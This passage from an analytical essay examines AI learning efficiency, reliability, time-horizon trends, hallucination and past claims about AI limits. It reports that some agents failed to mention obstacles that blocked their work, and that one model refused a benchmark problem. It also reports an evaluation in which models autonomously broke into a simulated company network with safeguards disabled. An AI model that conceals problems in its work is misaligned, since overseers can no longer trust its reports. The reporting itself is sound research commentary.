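$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

which is 1 bit at $p = 0.5$ but only 0.08 at $p = 0.01$. A model therefore learns slowest from the tasks it is worst at. To match AlphaProof's 100 million proofs, a person would have to write more than 3,400 a day for 80 years. Developers can run that many attempts when a computer checks the results, but that is no help with a mistake that comes up twice a year. The need for so many attempts also fits Patel's complaint about training models on one skill at a time.

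### What TasteVal measures

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. This doesn't show that AI has overtaken people in sample efficiency, because the study measured how well a researcher chooses experiments and not how much data the model needed to acquire that skill.

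The benchmark has eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing pretraining data or training a language model. The model proposes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it on a single H100 chip, and the model uses the results to plan the next one, with up to 40 hours of chip time in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and took the best attempt as the human standard. If the expert needs 40 hours to reach a score and the model reaches it in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. They averaged these ratios over repeated runs and problems. Opus 5.5's figure covers seven problems because it refused the eighth.

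The measure doesn't count the text used in pretraining or the tokens the model produces while thinking. A model could need 30,000 times as many words as a person to become a competent researcher and then waste less chip time than a human researcher. The multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, but that doesn't mean the gap in pretraining is closing at the same rate. Even within TasteVal, the quality of the models' final results, regardless of chip time, doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

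The conditions also favoured the models, because the problems came with quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four problems, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell by about half, though with so few problems the drop could be chance. However, an Opus 5.5 run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's, so the model might have done better with an equal budget.

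TasteVal could still matter indirectly, because a model that chooses experiments well might help researchers find a more efficient learning method. Training on 100 million tokens suits such a model because each run takes fairly little compute and gives a clear score. But when Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final submissions by originality, it found none with a component new to the literature. Most of the better ones combined or adapted known methods. The human experts' submissions contained no new components either, so the result shows only that 40 hours on one chip rarely produces a new idea, not that the models are less inventive than people.

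## Whether reliability improves fast enough

An agent that learned as quickly as a person would still be hard to employ if it failed at random. Yann LeCun argues that language models can't avoid random failures on long outputs because of how they generate text. Some of his other predictions about these models have been wrong, but this argument rests on arithmetic and has to be answered separately.

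A language model writes one token at a time, and LeCun supposes that each token has some chance $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, with no way back. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is still correct is then

$$(1-e)^n.$$

When $e$ is 1%, the chance that the answer is still correct is 37% after 100 steps and 0.004% after 1,000. Better training can lower $e$, but as long as it stays above zero, a long enough answer will almost certainly go wrong.

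The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent and never corrected. A model can detect an inconsistency in a later line and go back to fix the error, and a coding agent can test its program by running it. If an agent corrects a share $c$ of its errors, its effective error rate per step falls from $e$ to $e(1-c)$. Correcting 90% of errors would reduce a 1% error rate to 0.1% and raise the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to about 90%.

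The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November has 17 million lines of Lean, and it shows how much can be achieved by correcting mistakes. A writer who got each line right with a probability of 99.9999%, and never fixed a mistake, would finish a text that long without error about once in 24 million tries. Claude could write the proof because Lean rejects faulty steps, which can then be fixed. LeCun's argument is stronger when nothing exposes a mistake, as when an agent misreads a contract on page 2 of a long report and no later page contradicts it.

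Errors can also depend on one another in a way that makes long tasks harder than the formula implies. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) gave a small reasoning model chains of simple arithmetic in which each step uses the previous result. One version had 24 steps, and the other had the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. The model got the first 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Most of the drop seems to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and much less from the extra steps the model had to write. Accuracy fell even more for a model from another family. Both models are small, and the best current models handle long inputs much better.

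### Time horizons and half-lives

Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to whole tasks, using METR's time horizons. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays professionals to do self-contained tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their average time on each task as its length. It runs each AI agent six times per task, fits a curve of success against task length, and reads the horizons off that curve.

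In 2025 Ord suggested that an agent has the same chance of a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time that a task requires. Survival analysts call this a constant hazard rate. It gives the agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and the half-life is its 50% horizon $T_{50}$:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

The longest task on which the agent succeeds with probability $p$ is then $T_{50}\log_2(1/p)$. At 80% success, this is about a third of the 50% horizon, and at 99% it is about one seventieth. An agent that completes half of 12-hour tasks would complete 99% of ten-minute tasks.

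METR's measurements show a larger drop than Ord's model predicts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, found that the 80% horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, while Ord's model predicts about three times. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but the forum user tdko gives METR's figure as 25 minutes.

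Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits an analysis by Gus Hamilton that added one number, $k$, to the model:

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/T_{50})^k}.$$

In a Weibull curve, the failure rate is constant if the parameter $k$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton found that $k$ is about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Ord's first model assumes a constant rate, so agents do better on long tasks than it implies, and worse on short ones. METR uses a log-logistic curve instead, which fits the data slightly better.

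The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. The table applies each curve to GPT-5. It also shows the expected delay between one model reaching 50% success on a task and a later model reaching 99%, if horizons at every success rate double at the same pace.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Wait if horizons double every 4 months | Wait if they double every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
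| Constant failure rate | 44 minutes | 2 minutes | 24 months | 43 months |
| Log-logistic | 25 minutes | 29 seconds | 33 months | 57 months |
| Weibull | 25 minutes | 14 seconds | 37 months | 64 months |

*Calculated from the 50% horizon, with the last two curves also passing through METR's 80% figure.*

The disagreement is much larger when the curves are fitted to all of METR's data. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's, and calls these horizons "deeply uncertain". METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. To measure them, it would need many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would spoil the result, since no agent can reach 99% on a set of tasks if 2% of them are impossible.

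The assumption that reliability improves about as fast as ability has some support. In METR's original data, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days and the 50% horizon every 207 days. On that evidence, models become reliable at a task years after they first complete it half the time, so the earlier date is a poor guide for a company deciding whether to let agents work unsupervised.

More recent measurements are less precise because the tests are now too easy for the models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The trend seems more reliable than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that errors in human completion times could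 shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. However, equal percentage increases in the horizon don't represent equal progress. According to Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure. Some are still growing exponentially, but Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs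 useful.

### Agents that fail on the same tasks

In six runs at each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had been a coin toss, only about one task in 32 would have had the same result all six times.

This makes GPT-5 fairly consistent. Two-thirds of these tasks always came out the same way, so it would score at least 0.67 out of 1 on the measure that Rabanser and colleagues use. The pattern is common in METR's data. In an analysis that Zhao cites, every run had the same outcome in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

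Counting a task as solved only if several runs in a row succeed also separates consistency from accuracy. An agent that always solves the same half of its tasks scores 50% on four runs in a row, while one with a 50% chance on every task scores 6%. Zhao describes an analysis of METR's data in which the task length at which all four runs succeed half the time was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. The agents were more consistent than a constant failure rate would imply, since four successes in a row would then be as hard as one task four times as long, and the horizon would be four times shorter.

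Differences between tasks may also explain why the failure rate seems to fall. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on hard tasks and ten hours on easy ones, and half the tasks of every length are hard. It succeeds on 72% of one-hour tasks and 25% of ten-hour tasks. Someone who estimated a single constant failure rate from the one-hour tasks would predict 4% success at ten hours. The agent does better than that, even though its failure rate is constant within each task, because nearly all its successes on long tasks come from the easy ones.

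Zhao proves that METR's curves can't distinguish this explanation from one in which agents become less likely to fail as they work. The repeated runs even suggest that failure rates rise during a task, but only if the first hour of a ten-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task. Zhao tested that kind of assumption in an arithmetic experiment on small models, and the assumption didn't hold.

If an agent always fails on the same tasks, an employer can plan around the failures more easily, but rerunning the agent won't help. METR's 80% horizon grew steadily, while Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in reliability. Both can be true because the horizon combines skill with consistency, so it can rise even if agents are no more consistent on tasks at the edge of their ability.

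### Why models guess

When a model states a wrong fact, often no later step exposes the error. For example, a model asked for an obscure person's birthday may invent a date, which researchers call a hallucination. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proved that ordinary pretraining leads to such errors even when the training text contains none.

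Their main theorem relates a model's errors in writing to its errors in judging whether statements are true. Suppose someone shows a model an equal mix of true and false statements, and takes the model to accept a statement if it gives the statement a high enough probability. If this method misjudges a share $\varepsilon$ of the statements, then the model's own writing must have an error rate of at least about $2\varepsilon$, apart from some correction terms. So a model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones can't reliably write correct birthdays.

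For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model will get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. This is because the share of facts that appear once is a good estimate of the share that never appear, and the model can only guess at those.

These results apply to models whose probabilities broadly match the training text, which is what pretraining aims for. They don't apply to a model that declines to answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that a system could answer a fixed list of questions, reply "I don't know" to everything else, and never hallucinate. So the theorems apply to one stage of training and don't show that all language models must hallucinate.

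Kalai and colleagues blame later training and testing for the fact that hallucinations persist. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can only help. They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a mistake. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

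points from answering, which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 90%, a mistake costs nine points. Cursor's reward for Tab follows the same principle with a threshold of 25%.

OpenAI's own figures from 2025 show that a model can make far fewer errors by declining to answer some questions. On a test of short factual questions, the older model o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly. A small version of GPT-5 answered 22% correctly but only 26% wrongly, because it declined to answer the other 52%. The answers it did give were therefore much more likely to be correct. But an agent that stops whenever it is unsure leaves tasks unfinished and will need a person more often.

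A related fault is that agents sometimes hand in work without mentioning what went wrong. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, which shows that honest reporting doesn't automatically improve with ability. Extra instructions in Codex greatly reduced these omissions, which suggests that the fault is fixable.

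### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI's internal figures give a better idea of reliability at work because they cover tasks its researchers wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often coding agents finish such tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the rates for tasks of two lengths, measured by the estimated time a human would need. The last column shows the success rate we would expect for the longer tasks if the failure rate per unit of time were constant and they took twice as long on average. This is the square of the success rate for the shorter tasks.

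| Month | 2 to 4 hours | 4 to 8 hours | 4 to 8 hours, as a constant rate predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 21% |

The agents did better on long tasks than the constant-rate model predicts, as Ord's correction implies. Their success rate also varied by type of work, with 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

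Doubling the success rate in seven months is fast progress, but agents are still far from highly reliable. The odds of success on the shorter tasks, meaning successes per failure, rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds kept multiplying at that rate, agents would reach 90% success in early 2028 and 99% in mid-2029. This projection is rough because it rests on only two data points. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as they improve, which would hide some of the progress.

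Unaided success is a demanding standard, and agents complete many tasks with a little help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that at OpenAI, more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed a person to intervene at least once.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the same OpenAI report to argue that METR's tests greatly overstate what agents can do at work. Extrapolating METR's trend gives an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which works out to about 12 minutes. When the comparison uses matching models, METR's figure is still 33 times OpenAI's.

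The gap may be overstated, because the high figure is estimated from an index of general ability rather than measured, and some tasks at OpenAI may have been impossible for anyone. But METR itself describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work, and says agents do substantially worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. Naam's comparison shows at least that a date read off METR's chart is too early for unsupervised work in a real organisation.

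### A network attack that succeeded every time

Reliability can also jump from zero to near certainty within one generation of models. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network that the UK institute AISI had simulated. AISI reports that the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute then built harder networks. The hardest, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in.

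On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models broke in without human help in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) says that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra completed 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the last. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

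This is strong evidence against the idea that small errors must ruin any long task. An attack on a network takes many steps, and most of an attacker's attempts fail. The models recovered because the network gave clear feedback and they could keep trying.

Those conditions also limit what the result shows. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. If defenders were watching, one clumsy attempt might end the attack, so the same error rate could lead to a much lower success rate.

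Twelve successes in a row are also weak evidence of high reliability, because a model with a true success rate of 78% would have about a 5% chance of achieving them. To show with the same confidence that a model succeeds at least 99% of the time, a tester would need 299 successes without a failure. At more than five hours each, such tests are slow, which is one reason claims of very high reliability will lag behind the ability itself.

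### How reliable an agent has to be

The success rate that an employer needs depends on what it costs to check the work. Suppose a person would charge $H$ for a task, an agent's attempt costs $a$, and checking the result costs $c$. An employer who tries the agent first, and pays the person whenever the agent fails, spends $a + c + (1-p)H$ on average. This is cheaper than using the person alone when

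$$p > \frac{a+c}{H}.$$

If the person charges $400, the attempt costs $10 and the check costs $40, the agent needs to succeed only 12.5% of the time to break even. If the check costs $300, the agent needs to succeed 77.5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2's 41% on the Remote Labor Index would be more than enough in the first case but far too low in the second.

A low success rate on one task can therefore be more useful than a high one on another. OpenAI's 25% success rate on serving code may be useful if tests quickly expose bad code. The 79% success rate on monitoring training runs may not be enough to replace anyone if a person must also watch the run to find out what the agent missed.

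When nobody checks the agent's work, the reliability it needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If correct work is worth $v$ and a mistake costs $D$, using the agent pays only when $p$, the probability that its work is correct, is above $D/(D+v)$. For work worth $100, the threshold is 50% if a mistake costs $100, 99% if it costs $10,000, and 99.99% if it costs $1 million.

Most real checks fall between these cases, catching some mistakes and missing others. If an agent succeeds on 46 of 100 tasks and a reviewer spots 90% of its failures, the reviewer accepts 46 good results and about 5 bad ones, so roughly a tenth of the accepted work is wrong. If the agent doesn't mention that a file was missing, and the reviewer spots only 80% of failures as a result, that share rises to nearly a fifth. Reporting problems honestly can therefore matter as much as solving more tasks.

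In mathematics, even a tiny success rate is useful because a company can run thousands of attempts and keep the one that passes a proof checker. A video editor's mistakes are also fairly harmless, because the client sees the cut before the audience does and can ask for another. Doing a small business's taxes, which Patel gave even odds of being automated by 2028, requires a much more reliable agent. A wrong deduction may be discovered only in an audit years later, and checking the return properly means repeating much of the work.

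## How past claims about fundamental limits turned out

Optimists often argue that the present gaps will probably close because critics have repeatedly said neural networks could never do things that they later did. Amodei used a version of this argument in February when he recalled the old claim that models could handle grammar but not meaning. The strength of the argument depends on the quality of the list of past claims, which people usually compile from memory.

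A fairer list would include only testable claims that a named person or group made on a known date about a stated kind of system. The critic was wrong if that kind of system later passed the test, but right about the original kind if only a different kind passed. This distinction matters because Byrnes's claim is specifically about language models with frozen weights.

### From perceptrons to a pushed table

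In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied networks with a single layer of adjustable weights and proved that there are simple things they can't compute. The best-known example is "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Suppose the network outputs 1 when $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 > \theta$. It then needs

$$w_1 > \theta, \quad w_2 > \theta, \quad \theta \ge 0, \quad w_1 + w_2 \le \theta.$$

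The first two conditions give $w_1 + w_2 > 2\theta$, and $2\theta$ is at least $\theta$, so they contradict the last. No amount of training can remove this contradiction, and the 1969 result still holds.

Minsky and Papert also guessed that adding layers would be "sterile", though they called this an intuition that needed research. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. These networks easily learned exclusive or, so the guess was wrong, although the proof still held.

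*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) traces the history of a common-sense test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2011. A program reads "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large" and has to say what is too large. Changing "large" to "small" changes the answer, so a program that relies on simple tricks with word order gets only half the questions right. Levesque thought the test would be hard to game. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had scored 90.1% on the standard set. The improvement came from large pretrained transformers with extra training on problems of the same kind.

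Kocijan and colleagues, who include two of the test's creators, don't think these programs have common sense. Critics can fault any test after a program passes it, but Douglas Hofstadter objected to this one eight years beforehand. In February 2011, he warned Ernest Davis that the challenge would attract "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and leave understanding unsolved.

In his best-known example, given on Lex Fridman's podcast in January 2022, LeCun said that if you push a table, the object on it moves too, and that no text explains this. He concluded that a model trained only on text would never learn it, however large it became. Within about a year, text-only models were answering questions about this correctly, which required only larger models and training to follow instructions.

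The broader point about physical understanding held up better. Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), a group that includes LeCun, tested whether models react to videos in which something physically impossible happens, such as an object vanishing. Multimodal language models, which take in images as well as text, scored close to chance. A model trained to predict abstract representations of hidden parts of videos did better. A model could evidently describe the table correctly and still miss a physically impossible event in a video of it.

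Gary Marcus has often listed things that AI cannot do. In January 2020 he published everyday questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 answered most of them correctly later that year. In 2022 he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not be able to do by 2029. One was converting ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, and he seems likely to be wrong about that one, given the Lean proofs of 2026. Another was cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen, which looks much further off.

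### Composition and planning

In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni tested whether neural networks can recombine what they know. They trained recurrent networks, the standard design for language before the transformer, to turn commands into actions. After learning "jump" by itself and many phrases like "walk twice", the networks got only about 1% of new commands such as "jump twice" right. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues at Google reached at least 99% on the same benchmark by having a large language model break each command into parts first. The larger model was not enough by itself, since the same model reached only 16% with ordinary step-by-step prompting.

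In 2024 Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning, argued that language models "cannot, by themselves, do planning or self-verification". GPT-4 solved about a third of a set of block-restacking puzzles. That September, OpenAI's o1-preview solved 97.8%. On a version that replaced the words for blocks and moves with unrelated ones, o1-preview solved 52.8%, while earlier models had solved almost none.

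Kambhampati's group ran this test itself and treats o1 as a different kind of system. That distinction is debatable. Reinforcement learning taught o1 to reason, but o1 is still a transformer with frozen weights, so the claim was wrong as worded.

The next dispute was over the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs one at a time. In June 2025 researchers at Apple reported that reasoning models broke down as the number of discs grew. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Marcus took this as proof that even the latest models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning on problems unlike their training data. Solving the puzzle with $n$ discs takes $2^n - 1$ moves, so 10 discs need 1,023 and 15 need 32,767. Critics replied that writing out the longest solutions took more text than the models could produce, and that a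 short program solves any size. Marcus was right about a model working alone, but tools closed this gap, so the limit matters little to an employer whose agents can all run code.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

François Chollet released the first ARC-AGI test in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Chollet argued that more pretraining would not solve it. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and the far larger GPT-4o scored about 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 reached 87.5% by reasoning at great length before answering. ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests, calls late 2024 the moment "when AI moved beyond pure memorization". Chollet's claim held up for models that answer without reasoning first, which were still doing badly on the test in March 2026.

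ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has harder puzzles of the same type. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24.03%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation's technical report, described AI reasoning as "fundamentally constrained to knowledge coverage", and ARC Prize wrote in December 2025 that "we still need new ideas to achieve AGI". Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning entry a year later scored 91.25% and three other teams scored above 85%.

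ARC Prize launched the third version on 25 March 2026. It consists of small games whose rules and goal the player has to discover. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives the first two scores in this table.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard set-up | Provider's own set-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
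| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

In the standard set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider's version also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that these two changes tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the standard set-up, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. So part of the gap came from how the foundation ran the test. It can't have been the largest part, because scores in the standard set-up also rose from under 1% to 81%.

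In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize concedes that it was wrong to expect people to still need fewer moves than AI once AI could finish the games. About 500 members of the public had played the games, and the baseline for each level was the median number of moves among those who completed it. Astra needed fewer moves than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The full run cost around $17,000, while the foundation had paid people roughly $13 for each game they attempted.

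This result seriously challenges the argument about frozen weights, because the model learned unfamiliar rules from less experience than a person needed, without changing its weights. But each game is short and has fixed rules. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, and says the games lack the open-endedness of the real world.

Competitors disagree about what raised their scores. Simon Frieder's team built its agents on an open model and had them test guesses about each game in short bursts of moves. The agents saved confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts in files that persisted beyond the context window. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports a score of 75.56% on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard and credits many separate improvements. Tufa Labs, which won a prize midway through the year, told ARC Prize that its gains came from better base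 models and the ability to see images, and that hand-built tools had hurt performance.

### Gaps that remain open

Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989. Researchers have found ways to reduce it, but 37 years later a model taught twenty new facts in a row can still lose most of them.

LeCun has had more success with claims about learning speed. In March 2024, in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann Lecun*, he said that AI systems can't learn to drive in 20 hours, as a teenager can, or learn to clear a dinner table and fill the dishwasher, as a ten-year-old can. Driverless cars exist, but their developers needed far more than 20 hours of driving data. In *AI for the Real World*, Gamble quotes LeCun as saying that language models are "just never going to get there" on everyday common sense and planning. This newer claim is too vague to score because it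 has no test attached that could show it was wrong.

AI has closed the data efficiency gap with people on Atari games, but not in language. In 2016, Lake and colleagues pointed out that the deep Q network had played each Atari game for about 924 hours, while the people it was compared with had practised for two hours. In 2021, EfficientZero used a better training method to beat the typical human score after two hours of play per game. Language models still need thousands of times as many words as a person does.

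ARC-AGI shows the same split within one benchmark. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch on only the puzzles, and it scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that by December a model with 76 million weights, also trained from scratch, had reached 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is rapid progress, but the score is far below those of systems that start from a pretrained model.

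Sceptics' lists of unsolved problems from around 2025 mostly named the same ones: planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. Since then, planning has improved the most, at least in puzzles and games, while continual learning and data efficiency have improved the least.

| Claim | System in view | Outcome | What closed the gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
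| Minsky and Papert, 1969: can't compute exclusive or | One layer of weights | Still true | More layers | Right about the system |
| The same, 1969: more layers won't help | Layered networks | False by 1986 | New training method | Wrong |
| McCloskey and Cohen, 1989: new training erases old | Networks trained on one task after another | Partly solved | – | Still stands |
| Levesque, 2011: passing needs common sense | Any program | 90.1% in 2019 | Pretraining, practice on similar problems | Wrong |
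| Lake and Baroni, 2018: can't recombine | Recurrent networks | At least 99% in 2022 | Different design, better prompting | Right about the system |
| Chollet, 2019: more pretraining won't solve ARC-AGI-1 | Models that answer at once | 87.5% in 2024 | Training to reason | Right about the system |
| LeCun, 2022: can't learn about the pushed table | Text-only models of any size | Passed within about a year | Scale, instruction training | Wrong |
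| LeCun, 2024: can't learn to drive in 20 hours | AI systems of the time | Open | – | Still stands |
| Kambhampati, 2024: can't plan alone | Language models | 97.8% in 2024 | Training to reason | Wrong as worded |
| Marcus, 2025: can't do long Tower of Hanoi puzzles | Reasoning models alone | Solved with code | Tools | Right about the system |
| ARC Prize, 2026: reasoning limited to known subjects | Reasoning models | 100% on unfamiliar games | Better models, kept reasoning | In doubt |
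| ARC Prize, 2026: AI will need more moves than people | Leading models | Fewer moves on 96% of levels | Better models, kept reasoning | Wrong |

By this count, the critics were wrong five times and right about the systems they were discussing four times. Two claims still stand and one is in doubt. Scale alone overcame almost none of the limits on the list. The pushed table comes closest, but even there the models had also learned to follow instructions. This fits poorly with the simplest form of Amodei's hypothesis, though he would count reinforcement learning as part of the same approach. The record doesn't support those who expected a long wait either, since the new methods arrived quickly once researchers had a test to aim at.

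### How the optimists did

Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, wrote in 1965 that machines would be able to do "any work a man can do" within twenty years, but by 1985 they could not.

Geoffrey Hinton said in November 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The ten years ended last month. AI has become good at reading many kinds of scan, but radiologists also talk to patients and advise other doctors, and hospitals have kept hiring them. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton told the newspaper that he had meant only the analysis of images and had been wrong about the timing.

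Elon Musk promised in 2016 that a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 that more than a million robotaxis would be on the road the following year. Neither happened. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, but on a far smaller scale than Musk had promised. In a 2023 interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever compared language models to self-driving cars. He said a Tesla already looked as if it could do everything but still had a long way to go in reliability. If language models disappointed economically, he expected poor reliability to be the reason.

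Amodei's forecast about code is harder to score. In March 2025 he said AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. By September 2025 the 90% forecast was clearly wrong for the software industry as a whole. In the February 2026 interview with Patel, Amodei said it "happened, at least at some places", citing Anthropic and many of its customers.

He also called the forecast "a very weak criterion". The steps on his scale are, in order, writing 90% of the lines, writing all the lines, doing 90% of an engineer's tasks, doing all of those tasks, and cutting demand for engineers by 90%. Patel pointed out that compilers, which translate a programmer's code for the machine, already write all the lines that a computer runs.

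Hinton and Amodei were both roughly right about a narrow ability, but their listeners took them to be talking about a whole job. Optimists haven't always predicted progress too soon, though. Amodei's 2023 forecast about conversation came true on time, and AI became capable in mathematics years before most forecasters expected.

### Which claims get remembered and tested

The optimists' list of failed predictions is biased because people repeat the failures that make good stories. LeCun's prediction about the table is famous because it was so sweeping and failed so soon. Few people repeat his remark about the dishwasher, which has held up.

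A scored test also attracts people who want to beat it. Faisal counts 8,466 teams and 98,208 entries in the 2026 ARC competitions, with nearly $1 million in prizes. *ARC Prize 2025* warns that this creates new kinds of contamination, since a model trained on many similar puzzles may do well without the general ability the puzzles were meant to measure. Hofstadter had the same worry about Winograd schemas.

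Gaps without a test seldom get a score, so benchmark results can overstate the share of gaps that close. Suppose critics name 20 gaps, ten of which have a benchmark. If nine of those ten close but only two of the others do, the benchmarks show 90% of gaps closing, while the true figure is 11 out of 20, or 55%. These numbers are invented, but the bias would run in this direction whenever it is easier to make progress on something measurable.

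Sceptics are also biased, because designers of new benchmarks choose tasks that current models fail, which makes the gap look wide. The ARC Prize Foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas. A score near zero in its first month will be little evidence of how long the benchmark will remain unsolved.

### What this implies for continual learning

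The record supports a confident forecast that tests like Continual Learning Bench will be solved by the end of 2028. The Winograd schemas took about eight years to solve and ARC-AGI-1 about five, while ARC-AGI-2 took at most 20 months and ARC-AGI-3 about five months, if the provider's set-up counts. In November 2026, the best system on Continual Learning Bench captured about a quarter of the possible gain.

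The record of past claims supports a weaker forecast about learning a job over six months, which has no benchmark. A forecaster should multiply the odds that this gap will close soon by how many times more likely the record would be if the gap will close soon than if it won't. That factor can't be large, because people would remember and test much the same claims either way. A factor of 1.5, which is a judgement rather than a measurement, would raise a 50% probability of human-like learning on the job by 2030 to 60%, and a 20% probability to 27%.

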